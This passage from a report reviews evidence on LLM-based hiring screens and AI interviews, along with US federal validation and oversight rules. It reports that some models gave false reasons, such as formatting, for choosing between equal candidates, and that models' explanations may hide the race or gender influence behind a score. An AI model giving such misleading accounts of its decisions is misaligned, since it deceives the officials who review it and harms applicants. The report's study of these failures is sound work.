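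Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier reviews had applied large corrections to concurrent studies that didn't need them. They recommended correcting concurrent studies only when the researcher has credible figures for the spread of scores. They concluded that hiring methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

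The table compares their estimates with those in a widely used 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a guide. In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job. The last column gives the share of applicants picked who would be above-average performers if an employer picked the higher-scoring half.

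| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Above-average performers among those picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | below 0.10 | at most 53% |

Picking at random would give 50%. The revision suggests that structured interviews, rather than tests of mental ability, may be the best predictor of job performance, as noted in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* from SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists.

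Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the advice against correcting concurrent studies. Much depends on how closely the employer's original basis for hiring resembled the test. For example, an employer might hire the best 30% of applicants by interview and later give them a written test. If interview and test results correlate at 0.5 among applicants, the spread of test scores would be about 1.1 times as wide among applicants as among employees, and the correction would be small. If they correlate at 0.8, the ratio would be nearly 1.4, and leaving out the correction would noticeably understate the test's validity. Other critics object that the new estimate for mental-ability tests doesn't allow for how complex the job is.

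For an agency considering an LLM, the ranking of methods matters more than the exact figures. A résumé mostly records experience and education, and years of experience predict performance poorly. Even a model that extracts those years perfectly will predict poorly from them, though it may predict better from what the applicant did in that time. Answers to job-related questions give a model a better basis for prediction, but the 0.42 validity of structured interviews can't be assumed to apply to its scores, because that figure comes from human interviewers.

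### Agreement with recruiters

The easiest way to test an LLM is to compare its scores with those of human recruiters. Vaishampayan and colleagues (2025) did this for résumé matching. Anzenberg and colleagues (2025), who worked for the hiring-software vendor Eightfold, instead compared models' choices with employers' past hiring decisions. They tested Eightfold's own product against general-purpose LLMs. Neither comparison measures job performance.

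Let $a$ be the correlation between the model's scores and the recruiters' scores, and $h$ the correlation between the recruiters' scores and performance. The model's own correlation with performance can then lie anywhere in the range

$$ah \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-h^2)}$$

Suppose the model's scores correlate at 0.8 with recruiters' ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.2 with job performance. The model's criterion validity, meaning its own correlation with performance, could be anything from −0.43 to 0.75. If the model differs from the recruiters only by random noise, its validity is 0.16, slightly lower than theirs. The correlation between the model and the recruiters would have to exceed 0.98 to guarantee that the model's scores correlate positively with performance.

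A model and a manager could agree because they make the same mistake. Both could, for example, favour graduates of well-known universities for a job where the university makes no difference. There is also some direct evidence against treating managers' judgement as the standard. Roy and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues (2018), who found that employees stayed for less time where managers made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations.

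Agreement between a model and an experienced specialist is still worth measuring for minimum qualifications, and frequent disagreement is a warning sign. If they disagree on half of the applicants, someone should find out why.

### Tests with a known right answer

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified, so that they would not have to rely on recruiters. They collected 186 job descriptions and, for each, had two LLMs write a résumé that met exactly the listed requirements. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added the same number of preferred ones to make a stronger version. Nine models read the pairs and either picked a candidate or declined to choose.

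The researchers call the share of correct picks "criterion validity", but they didn't measure job performance. A score of 0.90 on their test can't be compared with a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews. The table averages the results for the résumés that each of the two LLMs wrote.

| Model | Correct when one qualification differed | Correct when three differed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% |
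| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% |

Llama 3.3's 47% is lower than guessing would give because it often refused to choose, which accounted for 94% of its errors. Most models erred this way, which does less harm than rejecting the better candidate if a person reviews the undecided cases. The exception was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors.

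Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points on more realistic material, namely anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 97% to 92% and Llama 3.3 from 72% to 43%. Models were slightly more accurate when the candidates differed in education (85%) than when they differed in soft skills such as curiosity (81%).

Castleman and colleagues also tested equally qualified pairs that differed in wording and in signs of race or gender. A valid screener should decline to choose between them, but most models picked someone more than 10% of the time. Some described the candidates as equal and then gave a false reason for the choice, such as better formatting. When the researchers required a choice, the models picked White men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. A model can therefore be good at identifying the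 better-qualified candidate and still favour one group when candidates are equal.

The test covers only the easiest kind of comparison, in which one candidate has all of the other's qualifications and at least one more. Most real choices involve trade-offs, such as a degree against five years of relevant work, and the method doesn't define a right answer for those. It also assumes that the job description is correct, so if the employer lists a qualification that makes no difference to the work, a model gets full marks for favoring candidates who have it. A high score therefore shows only that a model can compare applications with the stated requirements, though a low score is still a good reason to reject it.

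Roy and colleagues' audit has the same limit. Fifteen specialists checked that the hiring criteria were suitable and that the résumés were ranked correctly by quality. Their approval makes the ranking more credible, but it doesn't show that higher-ranked applicants would do better work.

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a screening tool will make the same decision when a résumé is reworded. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), the best LLM scored well above two keyword-matching programs on the study's measure of validity. But rewording changed the keyword programs' decisions only 4% to 5% of the time, and LLMs with good validity were not always as stable.

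### AI interviews and what happened after hiring

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment that followed people from the interview into the job. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that was hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European firms. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. They randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the rest choose.

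The AI used an LLM to hold a spoken conversation. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, who had up to 14 topics to cover. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test result, then decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants in the group | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
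| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of the three differences. They also surprised the company's recruiters, 48% of whom had expected AI interviews to reduce retention, while only 13% had expected them to increase it.

The retention gain came entirely from more people starting work. In the AI group, 2,653 people started and 2,172 (82%) were still employed a month later. In the human group, 763 started and 626 (also 82%) were still employed. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% retention advantage among people who accepted an offer and started, but the paper reports that advantage for everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. Equal retention is still a good result, because an employer that hires more people from the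 same pool might expect the extra hires to be worse. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) also reports that the productivity of hires did not decline.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI gathered better information. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, against 5.5 for the recruiters, and drew out more of the kind of conversation that predicted an offer in human interviews. Other features of the design may also have contributed. Recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, and they more often ended an interview early after deciding that the applicant didn't meet a requirement. In the AI group, recruiters judged a recording of an interview they hadn't conducted, usually with more material to consider. About 7% of the AI's interviews failed for technical reasons, and in 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to a machine.

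Recruiters scored the applicants in this experiment, so it does not test an LLM's judgement of them. It is therefore more relevant to the federal Tech Force's AI interviews than to an agency that lets a model rank people. Even so, a month in a call centre is a weak guide to two years of technical work, and Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured jobs. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position with the company after the study ended.

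*Better Together* (2025) tests an AI interviewer on applicants for software jobs. Some of its co-authors work for micro1, the company whose interviewer it examined. In one experiment, all the candidates took the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report. In the other, some applicants took the AI interview before any recruiter reviewed them, while the rest went through the usual process. Candidates whom recruiters picked with the AI's help passed the final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than those picked without it.

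This is better evidence than agreement on the same résumé, because the final interview gave candidates a new chance to show their ability. But the outcome is success in another interview, not job performance. If the AI and the final interviewers both reward fluent talk, the pass rate will rise whether or not fluent talkers write better software. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, warns that AI interviews may reward a communication style unrelated to job performance.

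### What federal rules still require

OPM deleted the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The main remaining rule on validity is section 300.103 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations (5 CFR 300.103).

Under eCFR's *Basic requirements*, a job analysis must identify the basic duties, the knowledge, skills and abilities they require, and the factors that are important in evaluating candidates. The employment practice must also have a "rational relationship" to performance in the job, and the agency must show that the practice was professionally developed. For a trainee post, the agency may judge relevance against the higher-level job that most trainees reach within a reasonable time.

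The section also forbids a minimum educational requirement unless a statute allows it. An LLM could easily break that rule without being instructed to, by treating applicants without a degree as disqualified because so many job adverts in its training text require one. An agency can test for this by submitting applications with strong experience and no degree.

Kupor tells agencies that AI-assisted steps remain subject to "job analysis and validation requirements" under this section. If an LLM drafts the job analysis or crediting plan, the agency has to check the draft independently against the job's actual duties before using it. If an LLM scores applicants, an official should be able to trace each score to the plan and to the applicant's own answers. An agency that can't do this should expect to treat the tool as high-impact AI, which requires extra safeguards.

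The section itself doesn't use the word "validation" or set a minimum correlation. Now that the Guidelines are gone, an agency could probably satisfy it with content evidence alone. That is reasonable for a model that checks licences or marks answers to a case problem. It is weak support for a model that returns a single overall suitability score, because a sound job analysis doesn't show that the model follows its instructions. The rules also don't define "professionally developed" for a prompt that a manager wrote quickly.

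### A validity study for benefits caseworkers

County benefits caseworkers decide whether families qualify for food or medical assistance. The federal rule doesn't bind a county, but a county that wants to score job applicants with an LLM could follow its steps, beginning with a job analysis. DCPAS's *Job Analysis Guide* (2021), written for the US Defense Department, recommends involving the hiring manager, a personnel specialist and at least one expert in the work. Here the experts would be experienced caseworkers, who might list interviewing families, checking proof of income, applying the eligibility rules, explaining refusals and meeting deadlines.

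The county then writes a scoring guide that ties each criterion to one of those duties. It could ask applicants to work through a short invented case, such as a family whose income changed mid-month, and have the model mark the answers. The experts separately mark a sample of the answers. If the model gives high marks to a well-written answer that applies the wrong income limit, the county has to fix this before going further.

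The cleanest way to test whether the scores predict job performance is for the county to score every applicant, hide the scores from hiring staff and supervisors, and select staff as usual. The scores then can't influence who gets hired or how supervisors rate the performance of those hired.

After a year, the county measures performance. Reviewers could recheck 30 randomly chosen cases for each caseworker, count the errors, and adjust for how hard the cases were. Two supervisors could also rate each caseworker independently. If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67, which raises the highest correlation the study could find between the scores and the ratings.

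The number of caseworkers the county needs depends on the correlation $r$ it wants to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

| Correlation among people hired | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 782 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.30 | 85 |

A county that hires 40 caseworkers a year would need almost five years to detect a correlation of 0.20 between scores and job performance. This helps explain why the Justice Department's lawyers consider such studies too much to ask of most employers. Counties could shorten the wait by pooling their data, but they would have to measure performance the same way.

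LLMs also offer a shortcut that older tests did not, because they can score past applications if the county has kept them. The county can then compare those scores with work its staff have already done. It should include people who have since left, because otherwise the study would omit many of the worst hires. It also needs the rejected applications to measure how much applicants' scores varied. The main weakness is that past applicants mostly wrote without AI help, so the scores may predict performance less well for today's applicants.

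Suppose the study covers 200 caseworkers and finds a correlation of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.33. If applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely as those of the people hired, the corrected estimate is 0.29, with an interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.46. The model probably has some value, but it could be anywhere from little better than counting years of experience to about as good as a structured interview.

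The county should therefore check whether adding the model's scores to the results of its interview or existing questionnaire improves predictions of job performance. If it doesn't, the only argument for the model is that it saves time. With enough data, the county should also check whether people from different groups who get the same score perform equally well on the job. If women with a score of 75 make fewer errors than men with the same score, the model is underrating women.

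The county should keep the applications and the performance data together after the study ends. When the vendor changes the model, the county can rescore the same applications and recalculate the correlation without waiting another year.

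## What records of deployed systems show

Employers that screen applicants with software build up records of who applied and who passed, but vendors seldom share these records with outsiders. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about four million such records from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants using computer games.

The pymetrics system is not an LLM and does not read résumés, so its pass rates can't be used to estimate an LLM's. But as in the study, combining results from many jobs can hide a disparity in an LLM's decisions, and an LLM that many employers share can reject the same person repeatedly.

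### Four million applications through one vendor

The researchers signed a data-use agreement with pymetrics. The company could review drafts for 30 days and ask them to remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings. The agreement barred the researchers from sharing the data, and their access ended in December 2025, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

The records run from December 2018 to December 2022. They cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenue above $5 billion.

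Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client's job, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people already doing it and trained a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants passed. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and a hiring manager was unlikely to consider applicants who weren't recommended. They did not see whom the employers hired.

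Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had published similarly reassuring totals. Bommasani and colleagues objected that US guidelines measure adverse impact job by job, while these totals combine unrelated jobs at unrelated employers.

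### How combining jobs can hide or create a gap

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance ($z$ is about 2.9). But the gaps run in opposite directions, so they cancel out in the total, even though group B applicants were at a disadvantage for job 1.

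Combining jobs can also produce a gap that exists in neither of them. A group's overall pass rate is

$$S_g = \sum_j w_{gj}\, s_{gj}$$

where $s_{gj}$ is the group's pass rate for job $j$ and $w_{gj}$ is the share of the group's applications that go to that job. Two groups with identical pass rates in every job will still have different totals if they apply for different jobs. Say an agency passes 60% of all applicants for clerk and 20% of all applicants for analyst. Group A sends 150 of its 200 applications to the clerk job, and group B sends 50 of its 200. Group A's overall rate is then 50% and group B's is 30%, an impact ratio of 0.6, although the agency treated the groups the same in both jobs.

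An auditor can remove the second problem by calculating how many people from each group would have passed the screening for each job at that job's overall rate, then adding up the differences from the actual numbers. For the clerk and analyst jobs, the differences are zero. The first problem remains, because group B's shortfall of 10 people in job 1 cancels its surplus of 10 in job 2, so the auditor also has to list the jobs separately. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example for New York City's audit rule appears to merge everything.

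However, calculating figures separately for each job leaves fewer applicants per job and requires many more comparisons. The researchers left out groups with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the significance threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. In the table, a position fails if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant.

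| Group | Positions analysed | Failing before correction | Failing after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.8% |

Even within a single occupation, a combined ratio can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which just passes, yet 15 of the 48 positions failed before the correction. Among the failing positions, about a quarter received 80% of the applications from Black people, so an auditor with little time should start with the jobs that attract the most applicants.

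Gaps between men and women were rare. When the researchers combined race and gender, however, 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's had gone to positions that failed the rule for their group. Part of that increase may occur because the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, and the highest rate tends to rise as the number of groups increases.

If every racial group applying to the failing positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, Asian applicants would have received 29,320 more recommendations and Black applicants 11,513 more. The Asian figure is larger because Asian applicants sent about five times as many applications. The shortfall was 3.75% of all applications from Asian applicants and 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants.

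The estimate counts missing recommendations, not missing jobs, and it could be too high or too low. The shortfall in positions that failed the test is probably somewhat overstated, because the benchmark group's rate may be high partly by luck and positions with large measured gaps are the most likely to fail. The total could also be too low, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and it leaves out all the smaller gaps in positions that passed.

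The researchers' summary for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, is less careful. It reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but 26% is the share of applications; the share of applicants was 30.7%. It also describes the tools as increasing racial bias, which the data can't establish because nobody knows whom these employers would have rejected without the software.

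### What a gap in the records can mean

Selection records can show a gap in pass rates between groups, but not its cause. The same gap could arise because the tool measured something irrelevant to the job, because an employer advertised more widely among one group and so attracted more unsuitable applicants from it, or because the groups differed in skills the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability, and they could not tell whether a different model would have served the employers equally well with a smaller gap.

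An agency that screens with an LLM can often narrow down the explanations for a gap in pass rates, because it has the applications. Suppose 200 of 400 men (50%) and 105 of 300 women (35%) pass a screen for a job that requires a licence. Specialists check the files by hand and find that 280 of the 400 men and 150 of the 300 women hold the licence, and that the model passed nobody without it. Among licence holders, 71% of men and 70% of women passed. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the licence requirement, and the agency has to ask whether the work needs it.

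If women with the licence had passed much less often than men with it, the auditor would look more closely at the model, perhaps by running a name-swap experiment on the same files. The specialists need to check each file for the licence themselves, because the model may have failed to detect it in some of them.

The pymetrics models received no names or résumés, and the company tried to remove bias from each one before using it, but gaps in pass rates still appeared. Similarly, the Texas teaching applications contained enough information to predict an applicant's race even after names and pronouns were removed. An agency can't treat the absence of race from a model's inputs as evidence of equal pass rates, whether the model uses game results or text.

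The size of the gaps found with pymetrics cannot be applied to LLMs. A pymetrics model learned from one employer's staff, so it could reproduce whatever was distinctive about them, while an LLM starts from general text and the agency's instructions. The experiments on LLMs also do not show how public applicants fared under an LLM that an agency was actually using. Gaebler and colleagues scored real applications for public jobs, but the scores did not affect who was hired. Jabarian and Henkel followed real hires for private companies, and human recruiters made the decisions.

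### Repeated rejection by a shared tool

An applicant rejected by one employer usually still has a chance with others. If each employer rejects a share $r$ of its applicants, and the decisions are independent, the probability that $k$ employers all reject the same person is $r^k$. At the average pymetrics rejection rate of 41.8%, this probability is about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. If every employer used the same score and cut-off, it would stay at 41.8% no matter how many times the person applied.

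The pymetrics applicants fell between these extremes. Of the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions, 10% failed every time. Only 522 people applied for ten, and 4% of them, or about 21 people, failed every time. The researchers also used each position's pass rate to calculate how many people would be expected to fail every time. The actual number was higher than expected, however many positions people applied for.

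Several features of the system linked the decisions about an applicant. Forty-two models served more than one company, and an applicant to two companies that shared a model got the same score from both. Twelve of the games were common to all positions. Results stayed on file for 330 days, so one bad session could hurt applications made months later.

In the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, fictitious applications were rejected repeatedly about as often as would be expected if each decision were independent. Bommasani and colleagues, who used the experiment for comparison, suggest that the excess of repeated rejections in their own data may therefore be distinctive to centralised screening.

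Kline and colleagues deliberately made their invented applicants about equally appealing, but real applicants differ, which weakens the comparison. Someone badly suited to a whole line of work would fail repeatedly even if a different person read each application, which alone would push the rate above the prediction for independent decisions. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. Shared models and shared game results surely account for some of the excess, but how much can't be determined from the study.

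A simulation better shows how much variety among models helps applicants. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 models, or 11%, so none was rejected by all of them. But people apply for a limited range of jobs. When the researchers drew only from models connected to an applicant's actual choices, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

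Public agencies are moving towards screening that varies less from one agency to another. When the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) evaluates candidates once and sends the results to many agencies, each agency starts from the same first decision. Sharing a commercial vendor can have a similar effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that eight of the ten largest federal agencies were using HireVue's algorithms in 2023. Agencies that share a vendor may still have separate models for separate jobs. With LLMs, buying from different vendors is only a partial safeguard, since two products may run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes.

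Rejection by a screening tool is also harder to get around in government. A financial analyst rejected by one vendor's tool can apply to a bank that doesn't use it, but someone who wants to inspect meat plants or decide asylum claims for the federal government has no other employer to try. If the same tool screens applicants for all the openings, a single error shuts that person out of the occupation until the agency rescores the application or changes the tool.

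Sharing a screening system also has advantages. A candidate who passes once can reach many openings, and small agencies can pool enough applicants to measure disparities that none of them could detect alone. Agencies can keep these benefits while limiting the harm if they score each application against the criteria for that job, let people be reassessed well within a year, and have specialists read a random sample of rejected files. They should also count people, not just applications. A platform that gives each applicant a permanent anonymous number can report how many of those who applied five times failed all five, which a single agency can't determine from its own records.

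### What an outside auditor can obtain

The most useful evidence is applicant-flow data, the number of applicants from each group who enter and leave each stage of a hiring competition. The auditor needs the counts from immediately before and after the model scores applicants. If the agency recorded only who reached the hiring manager, the auditor can't separate the model's effect from that of the officials who acted on its scores.

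Applicants can usually choose whether to state their race and sex, and the pymetrics data show how much can be missing. An agency will get more even coverage if it asks everyone at the time of application, before anyone knows the result. It should store the answers where neither the model nor the reviewers can access them.

Auditors can also use public-records requests, which is how Gaebler and colleagues obtained their Texas applications. An auditor of an LLM screen could ask for the model's instructions, name and version, the cut-off, the vendor's contract, any earlier bias audit, and pass counts by group for each job. Apart from the exemptions for trade secrets and personal details, the main limit is that agencies generally don't have to create a document that doesn't exist, so a request can't recover instructions that nobody saved.

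Federal rules require state and local governments to keep application forms and other hiring records for two years. That makes it possible to rescore old applications, but the rules apply to records an agency makes or keeps and don't specify what a log of an LLM's decisions should contain.

Federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses. An auditor can use these to find out which offices use a model in hiring and for what purpose, but the entries describe systems and don't normally include pass rates. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access to data, much as the European Union requires of very large online platforms. They fear their own findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily.

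Workforce reports are easier to collect but less informative, because they describe an employer's current staff. Every two years, state and local governments with 100 or more employees must file a federal report called EEO-4, which counts their employees by race, sex, job category and salary band. School districts file a similar report, EEO-5. Neither includes rejected applicants, so an auditor can't calculate a selection rate from them.

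The reports are also slow to show a change in hiring. A department might have 1,000 employees, 30% of them women, and replace 80 people a year. If a new screening model cuts women's share of new hires from 30% to 20%, and women and men leave at the same rate, women will still make up 28.5% of the department two years later. An auditor could easily mistake that drop for ordinary turnover. The reports are better for spotting long-standing imbalances, such as a job category in which a county employs far fewer Black workers than neighbouring counties do.

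### The proposal to end the EEO-4 report

In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish EEO-4 and its other workforce reports. The commissioners approved the proposal by two votes to one, with Chair Andrea Lucas in favour and Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat, against (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The EEOC estimates that about 6,607 state and local governments and 10,500 school systems would no longer have to file.

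The EEOC's main argument is constitutional. It reasons that by requiring employers to sort their staff by race, the government is itself classifying people by race, which it may do only for a compelling purpose and by narrowly tailored means. It argues that collecting figures from every large employer is not narrowly tailored, because most face no relevant allegation. The EEOC can instead request records from a particular employer after someone files a charge, and the proposal would not change that power.

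The EEOC also argues that the reports can encourage discrimination, because an employer who sees an imbalance may try to correct it by favouring one group. An employer with balanced figures may wrongly assume that it has complied with the law. The EEOC also criticises the racial categories, noting that the 1973 EEO-4 instructions counted people with origins in the Indian subcontinent as White. Finally, it objects to the expense, which it puts at more than $18 million in contractor costs over five years for all the reports it still collects.

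Opponents reply that discrimination will become harder to find. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that federal and state enforcement will suffer and that employers and researchers will lose information they use to decide what needs fixing. In *Does Your Employer Discriminate?* (Becker, 2026), former commissioner Chai Feldblum predicts a gap of several years in the data even if a later administration restores the reports. Becker adds that the figures have helped investigators identify the systemic discrimination behind some of the EEOC's largest settlements. Most of this criticism concerns the report that private companies file, but much of it also applies to governments.

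Cost is a weak argument for ending EEO-4. The EEOC estimates that ending it would save the agency $327,440 every two years, or about $50 for each government that files, though the governments would also save staff time. The constitutional argument is more serious but untested for these reports. Courts have often distinguished between recording people's race and using it to decide how to treat them, and in *Morales v. Daley* (2000) a federal court in Texas upheld the census questions on race partly on that basis.

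Relying on individual charges is especially problematic with automated screening, because a person must suspect discrimination to file a charge, and a rejected applicant cannot see how the model scored anyone else. EEO-4 data alone would seldom expose a biased screen, but they can give an investigator a reason to ask for the hiring records.

The proposal would also end the requirement that governments with as few as 15 employees keep the information needed to complete EEO-4, even if they are too small to file it. Governments would still have to keep general hiring records for the usual period, and Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026) notes that state and local reporting rules continue to apply. The comment period closed in August. Becker reported that a final rule could follow by the end of September, but the EEOC does not appear to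 have issued one by early December.

The EEOC's separate plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines could do more damage to LLM audits. The Guidelines call for larger employers to keep records, for each job, of how their selection procedures affect applicants of each race and sex. Auditors need these records to calculate impact ratios. Without the Guidelines, a county could still keep them voluntarily, but if it didn't, an outside auditor might have nothing to request.

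## Whether human review corrects the model

Agencies and vendors often respond to concerns about a screening model's errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. In the federal government, a tool can now be legally exempt from most of the usual safeguards if an official independently reviews the record behind its output. That arrangement works only if reviewers notice when the model is wrong.

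### The federal safeguards

The Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, which oversees how federal agencies operate, set the safeguards in April 2025 in a memorandum known as M-25-21. They apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to things such as employment. OMB presumes some uses to be high-impact, and pre-employment screening for federal jobs is one of them. For a high-impact tool, an agency must:

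1. Test it before deployment in a way that reflects real use. If the vendor withholds the model, the agency can send it queries and examine the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the tool for poor performance and harmful effects.
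4. Train the people who use its output.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice for a particular tool after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must recertify it every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

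OMB states that a tool can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Human review can therefore take a tool out of the high-impact category only if the review changes the basis for the decision.

### The principal-basis test

In the August 2026 guidance, Kupor argues that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision. A signature alone isn't enough because the agency has to identify what in fact justified the decision, an inquiry Kupor calls "functional, not formal." The table shows how this applies to the main uses.

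| Use of AI | What the official must do | What makes the use high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting position descriptions and announcements | Review, revise and adopt the draft against federal job standards | Adopting the draft without substantive, documented review |
| Drafting job analyses, crediting plans and interview questions | Validate the draft against the job's real duties before anyone uses it | Skipping the validation or failing to document it |
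| Checking qualifications, eligibility or veterans' preference | Read the whole application and justify the decision from the source documents | Approving the AI's findings without reviewing the record |
| Proposing rejections or explaining matches | Record an independent conclusion that cites the application and the job analysis | Restating the AI's reasons without checking them |
| Scoring or ranking applicants | Confirm that each score follows from the crediting plan and the applicant's own answers | Certifying scores that no one can trace |
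| Checking the file before an offer | Verify any flag that could remove a candidate | Letting the output affect a candidate's rating, rank or eligibility |

For qualification checks, the AI must also identify the documents that support each finding, and the agency must check a sample of the findings for accuracy, especially those that would remove an applicant from consideration. These conditions are so demanding that an official who followed them would reach the same result without the AI.

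The standard for scoring is looser, because the official may review how the AI derived a score "in summary form". With an LLM, that summary may be the model's own account of its reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found that such accounts may not mention race or gender even when these changed the decision. An official could therefore match every point to a line in the crediting plan and still certify a score that depended partly on the applicant's name.

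An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides its screening tool isn't high-impact. An official documents the facts that overcome OMB's presumption that it is and notifies the chief AI officer, who can revisit the conclusion. This is easier than getting a waiver, which only the chief AI officer can grant and which covers only the practices listed in it. Kupor supplies model wording for both and tells agencies to submit them separately. In the waiver request, the agency explains why a practice would be harmful or unworkable, lists the remaining controls, such as audit logs, and proposes how long the waiver should last.

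Some duties apply however the agency classifies the tool. AI-assisted steps must still rest on a job analysis under 5 CFR 300.103. Before deployment and periodically afterwards, the agency must also verify that:

- ranking and referral apply veterans' preference correctly;
- applicants with disabilities can use the AI-enabled steps and get accommodations;
- applicants' data stays in authorised tools with privacy protections;
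- officials document each hiring action so that someone can audit it;
- applicants can still ask for reconsideration of an adverse eligibility finding.

None of these duties requires the agency to compare pass rates by race or sex.

### The dispute over the memo

According to Starr, OPM issued the memo because agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Starr gives the example of a minimum-qualifications check, where the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome. Software that highlights the relevant lines helps the official find them but doesn't become the basis of the decision. This argument is persuasive for highlighting, where the official can see at once whether a line supports the finding, but less so for a proposed rejection or a score, which already contains a judgement.

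Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. The objection is that an agency may apply none of the seven practices to a tool that greatly affects an outcome but does not formally decide it. This objection applies above all to AI summaries and recommendations about applicants.

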